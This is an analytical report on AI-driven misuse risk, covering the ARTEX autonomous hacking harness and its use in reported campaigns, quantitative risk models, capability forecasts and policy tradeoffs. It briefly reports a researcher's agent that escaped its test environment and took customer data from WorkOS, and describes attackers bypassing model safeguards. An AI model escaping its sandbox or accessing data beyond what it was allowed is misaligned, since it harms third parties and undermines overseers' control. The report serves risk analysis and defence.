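The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, reports attacks since at least August on organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, health care and several other sectors. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours after choosing a target. The alert and Zorz's article together describe a wide range of users.

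| User | Apparent aim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| An unidentified attacker, probably a criminal | Money | Personal information on about 67,000 people, taken from South Korean financial institutions |
| Unnamed attackers, since August | Theft of passwords, keys and data | In one case, five minutes from the start of the search to the theft of data |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | Access to technology suppliers and, through them, their customers | A break-in at the software company ConnectWise and attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems |
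| Vapor Panda, a group linked to China | Espionage | More than 200 organisations targeted in 11 days |
| A security researcher | A test of AI hacking ability | An agent that escaped its test environment and took customer data from WorkOS |

In the last case, the researcher did not mean to attack WorkOS and says they deleted the data, so it was not misuse. But it suggests that the tool needs little direction to do damage.

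The ConnectWise figure of more than 2,250 customer systems is best read as the number the group could try to sign in to, not the number it broke into. The FBI says the compromise "enabled access" to those systems, but Zorz describes attempts to sign in. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying the group could "reach" that many systems at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. According to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), Microsoft also said that most of the group's targeting failed, although the group gained lasting privileged access at many organisations.

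Most of the named users were already experienced. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that used the tool to "accelerate their existing workflows", including Storm-0940, which had been active since 2021. These groups had been breaking into networks for years before anyone published a harness for it. ARTEX saved them from having to build one, though some of them might have built one anyway.

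The FBI nevertheless says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The claim is plausible and fits RAND's test of a commercial coding agent. But neither of the two campaigns the FBI singles out clearly involved such a person. Storm-0940 carried out the attack on ConnectWise, and CrowdStrike could not identify who was behind the campaign in South Korea, so that attacker's skill is unknown.

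Security firms are also much more likely to write about a state-backed group they already follow than about a beginner who broke into a small business. The low-skill forum members Hughes and colleagues studied are the obvious customers for a tool like ARTEX, but the study ended just before ARTEX was released. A similar study of forum posts from the autumn could show whether those people tried ARTEX and whether it worked for them.

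### The campaign against 200 organisations

The best-documented use of ARTEX began on 17 October, nine days after its developer withdrew it. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group the firm has tracked since 2021. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, the offices of a European president and prime minister, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors and nuclear technology.

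It is less clear how many of these targets the group broke into. CrowdStrike told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that it had confirmed a compromise, or had moderate confidence in one, at about 70 per cent of them. The article's headline counts all of these as compromised, giving a total of 140. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed further activity inside the networks of nine. Nine is a minimum for serious intrusions and a poor guide to the total, because an intruder who gets in and does nothing more may have failed to get further or may be keeping the access for later.

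The speed was new for a campaign of this size. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that in the 15 years the firm had tracked human intruders, they typically entered up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX the figure could exceed 1,500, nearly 40 times as many. This somewhat exaggerates the gain, because an agent that tries everything will waste more commands than a person who knows where to look.

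ARTEX also used a great deal of computing. In a single intrusion, its planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $140, and 200 intrusions of the same size would cost $28,000. At $3 per million, those totals would be $4,200 and $840,000. The FBI found that cheap Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash family, dominated on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. Price may be why, though the FBI also mentions the models' capabilities and their lack of observable safeguards.

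The Hacker News reports that a human operator still supervised the agents, telling them what to look for, stepping in to steer them towards the objective and dealing with security software on the victims' computers. In one intrusion the operator gave the agents access keys that had gone unchanged for years. A beginner with the same copy of ARTEX would not have had those keys and might not have known when to correct the agents.

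CrowdStrike thinks ARTEX let Vapor Panda's small team pursue more targets than it could have handled manually, while the group's mission stayed the same. On this account, the tool added more to the group's labour than to its ability.

### Two readings of the same attacks

Meyers told ABC News in December that a larger change had taken place. A few years ago, he said, would-be hackers might have had the intent but not the computer skills. With harnesses like ARTEX, "capability has been outsourced, and now you only need the intent". In the same report, Guillaume Valadon, head of research at the security firm GitGuardian, said that even his grandmother, who does not own a laptop, could use ARTEX. Both men know the tool well, but they were giving their impressions of how easy it looks, and experts can misjudge what confuses a beginner.

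Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, stresses that recent AI-assisted attacks involve little that is new. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November, three of its staff describe a rise in these attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports their view that none of the weaknesses were novel and that the AI agents used tools already within a typical attacker's reach. The agents also generated enough unusual traffic for defenders to notice. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

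Meyers and the NCSC disagree less than they appear to. Meyers also told ABC News that the AIs had found no new types of weakness and were doing what humans would do, only faster and against more targets. The NCSC wrote that harnesses of this kind all contributed to "an uplift in capability", but its staff identified the change as the speed and persistence of attacks at low cost, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

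A hypothetical example shows how much difference speed alone can make. Suppose that 200 organisations each have 50 minor systems connected to the internet, and that a few of these 10,000 systems have an old, well-known weakness. Checking each system takes 20 commands, so checking them all takes 200,000. At 40 commands an hour, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. At 1,500 an hour, the agents would finish in 133 hours, which is less than six days if they run continuously. The greater speed makes the search practical, although the weaknesses and the skill needed to exploit them are unchanged.

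The FBI similarly says that ARTEX is good at finding flaws in systems that organisations neglect, such as supplier portals and old, little-used services. Many organisations have tolerated these flaws for years without harm, partly because searching for them was not worth a skilled intruder's time. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, makes much the same argument about the growing threat.

"Nothing new" is true of the methods but could mislead an organisation about its risk. Meyers's statement also goes too far if he means it literally. An attacker also needs money for tokens and a target with a weakness, and most of Storm-0940's attempts failed even though its members had years of practice. Intent may well be enough to break into somebody, but not into a particular well-defended organisation.

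Noisy traffic helps defenders only if someone is monitoring it. The FBI points out that the noise may set off alarms but that a fast attack leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. WorkOS detected the researcher's agent late and acknowledged failings in its security. A company that reviews its alerts every morning could miss an entire three-hour intrusion, however noisy. Martin also reports the NCSC's warning that developers may put more effort into making future harnesses stealthy.

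### Packaged tools before AI

Hacking tools that let people draw on others' expertise existed long before ARTEX. Metasploit, from 2003, is a free collection of ready-made attack programs for security testers. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, helps testers imitate an intruder already inside a network. Criminals and spies adopted both. Zorz writes that ARTEX is following the same path "only much faster", although she gives no figures for the older tools.

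The older packages spared their users a lot of programming but left them most of the decisions. Someone using Metasploit still had to work out which program suited the target, why an attempt had failed and what to try next. A beginner without the operating skill to make those decisions would soon get stuck. ARTEX hands many of them to a model, so it supplies some operating skill as well as assembly skill, but only if the model can make them well.

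This makes it difficult to tell how much of the rise in attacks was due to packaging and how much to better models. ARTEX does nothing without a model, and a 2022 version would have been almost useless because no model then could have planned an intrusion. But the models of 2026 might not have caused the same rise in attacks without ARTEX.

The timing suggests that packaging mattered a good deal. Over the summer of 2026, models from four leading companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. Yet on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes companies were issuing. CrowdStrike then saw attacks by hackers using AI agents rise from about 45 in September to 126 in October. Capable models had existed for months before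 this rise, whereas ARTEX had only just become popular.

That is still weak evidence about cause. CrowdStrike began publishing reports on ARTEX in October and was presumably looking harder for attacks like these, so it may have found more of them. Criminals may also have been gaining access to better cheap models. Or they may have needed a few months to notice what AI could do, with or without a popular tool.

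The spread of rival harnesses provides a slightly better comparison. Several were available before ARTEX, and *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes Chinese-linked hackers using one called CyberStrikeAI. The researchers who counted control panels found that ARTEX, though the newest, was by far the most widely deployed harness of its kind. Model quality is unlikely to explain that gap, since users of rival harnesses could also choose capable models. ARTEX may have been easier to use, or it may just have received more publicity, some of it from government warnings. Its wide deployment also doesn't prove that it was the most effective harness.

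The NCSC had expected both developments. Its earlier assessment of threats up to 2027 judged it highly likely that the spread of AI hacking tools would give more state and non-state groups the ability to break into systems. On 1 December 2026, it addressed the models themselves in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC describing the Astra models' success on Zero Energy as "a significant step up in cyber capability".

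Advances in AI models and in tools like ARTEX make each other more dangerous. Thousands of people already have ARTEX or something like it, and they can connect a stronger model as soon as one is available to them, without learning anything new.

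## Forecasts and risk models

How much harm stronger models will add over the next few years depends on what limits offenders now.

### What each constraint predicts

In a hypothetical group of 100 offenders, each attempts one crime a month. With their current models, an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, so the group succeeds about once a month. A company then releases a model that would raise the chance to 5 per cent, but its safeguards keep out all but 20 of the offenders. The expected number of successes rises to 20 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.01 = 1.8 a month. Some months later, an equally capable open-weight model becomes available to all 100, and the expected number rises to 5 a month. If model capability is the binding constraint, harm should therefore rise twice for each generation of models, and the rise after the open-weight release may be much larger than the first.

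Suppose that everyone has the better model but only 10 of the 100 can build the software it needs to carry out the crime. The other 90 never succeed, so the group manages 0.5 crimes a month. If somebody gives away working software, the rate can reach 5 a month within weeks, without any new model. Earlier model releases would have had little visible effect because only 10 people could exploit them, whereas all 100 will be able to exploit later ones. A shortage of people who can build the software can hide the danger of better models until the shortage ends.

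If invention is the limit, harm should stay low for long periods and rise when an idea becomes public and others copy it. If motive is the limit, harm should follow the number of people who want to cause it, which may change with a war or a police crackdown but usually not with a model release. In both cases, harm should grow slowly overall. Even if motive is the limit, a model that makes crime easier might have some effect by tempting people who would otherwise not have bothered.

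AI's effect on misuse should differ between biology, hacking and fraud because materials and defences limit each field differently. In biology, better advice would change little while people could not get the materials or facilities, but its effect might appear suddenly if those became easier to get. Hackers need almost no materials, so their success depends more on defences. Harm from hacking might rise after each new model and fall again as organisations fix the weaknesses it exposed. Fraud should depend on how effective banks' checks are and how suspicious potential victims are.

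The rise in attacks after ARTEX spread looks most like the jump that a free harness should cause, but new models are released so often that almost any increase in harm will come soon after a release. The attackers' past records could help separate the effect of the harness from that of a new model, because a better model in an existing harness should mostly improve the results of people who were already attacking.

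### A year of ransomware in four numbers

Risk modellers estimate the yearly damage from misuse by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. A free harness would mainly add attackers. A better model would raise the chance of success, and stronger defences would lower it.

Researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI built nine models of this kind for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They explain the calculation most fully for moderately skilled ransomware groups that attack businesses with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They estimate that, without help from AI, about 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year, and 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. The average ransom is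 about $550,000, but only 30 per cent of victims pay, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 and bring the total damage per success to about $0.8 million.

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The result looks more precise than its inputs are. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. The researchers chose 200, giving most weight to the lowest figure, which reflects how much work a ten-person group can handle. They considered anywhere from 1 to 40 groups plausible. As a check, they scaled up the ransom income to cover everyone they believe does this work and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024.

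To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking tasks. Most of the answers came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the experts' ranges 100,000 times and multiplying them each time. The table gives the most common value and the range containing 90 per cent of the draws.

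| | Simple calculation without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 0.064 | 0.016 (0.004 to 0.151) | 0.044 (0.013 to 0.176) |
| Damage per year | $102m | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

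The first column is not comparable with the others, because it multiplies single best guesses, while they report the peak of a skewed distribution, where a minority of very high values raises the average but does not move the peak. Comparing the first two columns would therefore wrongly suggest that AI makes ransomware groups less effective and adds nothing to the damage. The last two columns are comparable, and the most common value for damage nearly doubles between them, but the ranges overlap so much that even this result is weak.

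The simulated experts may also have underestimated the increase in damage. Nine human specialists answered the same questions for this one scenario and expected a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the specialists' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. This weakness matters because a tool like ARTEX would change those quantities most.

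AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increases, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The estimated risk rose most for phishing by amateurs, which is hard to reconcile with the FBI's phishing figures for 2023. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but hardly increased the number targeting large ones, as one would expect if large companies' defences were still the limiting factor.

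The two lower estimates, for top-level espionage and for ransomware against large companies, are partly an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave. These were narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for attacks without AI, which removed the highest values and lowered the average.

The SaferAI models hold defences fixed because the researchers think attackers will probably adopt AI sooner than defenders. The researchers also assume that every attacker can get unrestricted use of the AI. They suggest adding a fifth factor for access, which could be 0.5 if safeguards kept out half the attackers and would return to 1 once an equally good open-weight model appeared.

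The method is poorly suited to new kinds of crime because it multiplies existing numbers of attackers and attempts, which are zero for a crime that nobody has yet committed. The researchers acknowledge that entirely new threats need a different approach. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their inputs are also dated. The best AI in their table solved 55 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5 per cent in another, but the Astra models' success on Zero Energy suggests that the right-hand column is now the better guide.

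### Forecasts of epidemics and worms

Researchers cannot check models of biological attacks against annual losses, so they ask people to forecast the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that language models had reached several milestones, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

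Those percentages are annual risks. At a constant 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3 per cent, rising to about 14 per cent if the annual risk is 1.5 per cent.

Most of the experts in the study did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts meant their conditional answers, their estimates should now be closer to the higher one they gave for this case. An expert might instead decide, because the milestone came so early, that the test was a poor sign of danger. The mid-2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit, which gives some support to the second response, though only for models of that generation.

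*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reaches similar figures by estimating each component of the risk. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which the paper estimates would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on rare but extremely deadly epidemics.

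Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the GovAI model and gave similar medians. Their agreement gives the model only limited support, because people who read an estimate before making their own tend to stay near it. The model and the institute's survey also cover different events, since a human-caused epidemic need not involve a lone attacker or be deliberate. The model assumes that AI raises the share of capable graduates by 10 percentage points, which nobody has yet shown. A trial could test part of this assumption, which makes it more useful than a general worry about biology.

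GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines destructive programs that spread by themselves, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. It identifies one rare kind of software exploit as the main bottleneck, an unusually explicit claim that capability is the binding constraint. In a small pilot survey, security experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk if the ability to produce such exploits were widely available. In that scenario, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates assume that the ability has spread, so a year without such a worm would not refute them.

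The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible before 2030, and leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. It judged that AI systems at the time could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones made that judgement out of date.

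### The pace of progress

How soon the conditions in these forecasts are met depends on how fast models improve. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate. The horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

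Researchers also measure time horizons for hacking, and forecasters who relied on them had to revise their forecasts quickly. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, which would mean nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean an almost sixfold increase. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed the faster trend.

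Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest software time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a plausible range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

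These horizons are less exact than they look. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more reliable than any claim that a model can do, say, a 27-hour job.

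A deeper objection is that tasks with checkable answers are unlike most work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares an estimated time horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80 per cent reliability, with OpenAI's and Google's data on the work their own staff give to AI. He calculates that the estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

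Naam's comparison is a useful warning about office work and research, where much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a good result. It applies less well to breaking into a computer, because an agent can usually tell whether it got in and try again if it didn't. Deciding what to steal, avoiding notice and turning access into money are more like office work. This fits the records of 2026, in which people mostly made those decisions themselves. Another objection is that staff may give AI tasks that nobody could do, which Naam answers in an addendum.

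Progress could speed up again if AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but lacks decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot judge this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

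### How far open-weight models trail

For misuse, when an ability becomes available without supervision may matter more than when it first exists. The gap between the two dates is months long and varies by ability.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, general ability | 177 days |
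| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had set earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking benchmarks. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported Barry's result on 23 October.

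Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than they do in general, which gives defenders a little more time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap holds, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability will appear between mid-May and mid-June 2027, and anyone with suitable hardware will be able to run it without OpenAI's safeguards. But the gap may not hold. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Extrapolating two noisy trends that far is risky, and METR's newer estimate has the leading models improving faster than Mozilla's does.

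Benchmark scores are also not enough to predict what effect the arrival of such a model would have. Running a large model takes expensive hardware or a hosting company, which can refuse customers. But attackers who used ARTEX already favoured cheap Chinese models, so many of them would need to change very little.

### Whether defences and slow adoption matter more

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI capabilities quickly lead to harm. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people and institutions changing how they work. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences.

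Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse rests partly on how little context a model has. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from password theft, since the harmful part lies in the link, the recipient or the sender's intentions. A developer who tries to make a model impossible to misuse must therefore either block a lot of innocent work or miss a lot of harm. Email filters, browsers and banks have more of the context. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, and that defenders should use AI to strengthen them, for instance by finding software flaws before criminals do.

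Much evidence supports them, including the phishing figures, the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, and the NCSC's confidence in ordinary good practice. After METR's November update, Kapoor told a reporter he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

One reply is that slow adoption delays defenders more than attackers. A hospital that wants to use an AI security tool has to buy it, test it and train its staff, and a failed update could interrupt treatment. A criminal can simply download a harness and loses nothing if it breaks. Criminals were also slow to adopt AI in the three years before 2026, which suggests they had no tool worth adopting. Attackers were using ARTEX in real attacks within weeks of its publication.

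The argument is also weaker for harms where a single attack could be catastrophic. If ordinary offenders take ten years to adopt a technology, fraud and hacking will probably grow slowly. But the average adoption time matters less for epidemics, because one unusually early adopter could do most of the damage. Anderljung and Hazell make the related point that governments try to keep states from getting nuclear weapons because defending against them is so difficult.

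Finally, defences can become inadequate if they are not maintained, because faster searches make old, tolerated weaknesses dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is a reason to repair the defences, and their argument still holds as advice about where to spend money. The prediction that harm will arrive slowly looks weaker for hacking now than it did in 2025. It still looks fairly strong for fraud and political persuasion, where offenders have to win over people who can lose interest or become suspicious.

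### What each answer implies for policy

If capability is the binding constraint, the obvious policy is to restrict what models will do or who may use them. Anderljung and Hazell weigh such restrictions by what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the harm a measure prevents against the legitimate use it destroys. Their formula multiplies four ratios:

(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

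A result above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and that a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. A filter catches 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of ordinary requests, and blocks whatever it catches:

(1 ÷ 10,000) × 1,000 × (0.9 ÷ 0.01) × 1 = 9

The filter is well worth having, even though about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are innocent. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI detector that caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. A filter with that accuracy would not be worth having, because the result would be about 0.3.

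If an equally capable open-weight model appears and 95 per cent of the blocked offenders switch to it, blocking a misuse has only a twentieth of its former effect. The result for the good filter falls from 9 to 0.45, while legitimate users lose as much as before. On this reasoning, a restriction on hacking requests delays misuse by about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, currently six or seven months. That may be enough if software companies use the time to find and repair flaws. The calculation is more favourable for restrictions in biology, where a single misuse could do so much harm that preventing a few might justify a crude filter.

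Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that act later, when more of the context is visible. They favour restricting capabilities when those later measures fall short, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be targeted. Phishing does not meet these conditions well, for much the same reason that Narayanan and Kapoor give. Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging a user's behaviour over many requests rather than one at a time. They also suggest keeping the details of detection secret, because users who know them are harder to deter, just as drivers slow down less if they know where the speed cameras are.

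Vetted access goes further by checking the person. A security company and a criminal may make the same request, and no filter on the request can tell them apart, but a check on identity and employer might. The checks disadvantage students, small firms and researchers in countries that the developer distrusts. They are also much less useful if criminals can steal a vetted customer's account, as several did with ordinary accounts in 2026. Specialists who responded to GovAI's survey on worms disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

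A shortage of assembly skill is harder to preserve by policy. A developer cannot take back a published harness, as the spread of ARTEX after its withdrawal showed. Authorities could ask developers to vet users before publication, but this would not stop developers who refuse, and it would deprive honest testers of free software. Model companies can look for a known harness in their traffic and close the accounts that use it, except when the harness runs on open-weight models.

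If misuse is limited by motive, policing and the threat of punishment deserve more funding than controls on models. If it is limited by ingenuity, researchers and journalists should think harder before publicising a new kind of misuse. But defenders also need to hear about it, and offenders show little sign of lacking ideas.

Where materials are the limit, governments can act without regulating AI. The Belfer Center recommends that American companies screen every order for synthetic DNA or RNA longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence) and verify the customer. It also proposes federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment and a register of its owners. Such rules would inconvenience some legitimate laboratories, but far fewer people buy synthetic DNA than use chatbots. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert thought that mandatory screening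 and stronger safeguards on AI models would together bring the annual risk back down from 1.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The experts judged the two measures together, so the effect of each alone cannot be worked out from this figure.

If defences are the limit on misuse, money is best spent strengthening the weakest ones before attackers reach them. For hacking, this means protecting the small companies and neglected systems that faster searches now make worth attacking. Many of their owners cannot afford a security team. For biology, the Belfer Center proposes systems to detect outbreaks early. These would also help against natural epidemics, so they could be worth paying for even if forecasts of AI-enabled attacks turn out to be far too high.
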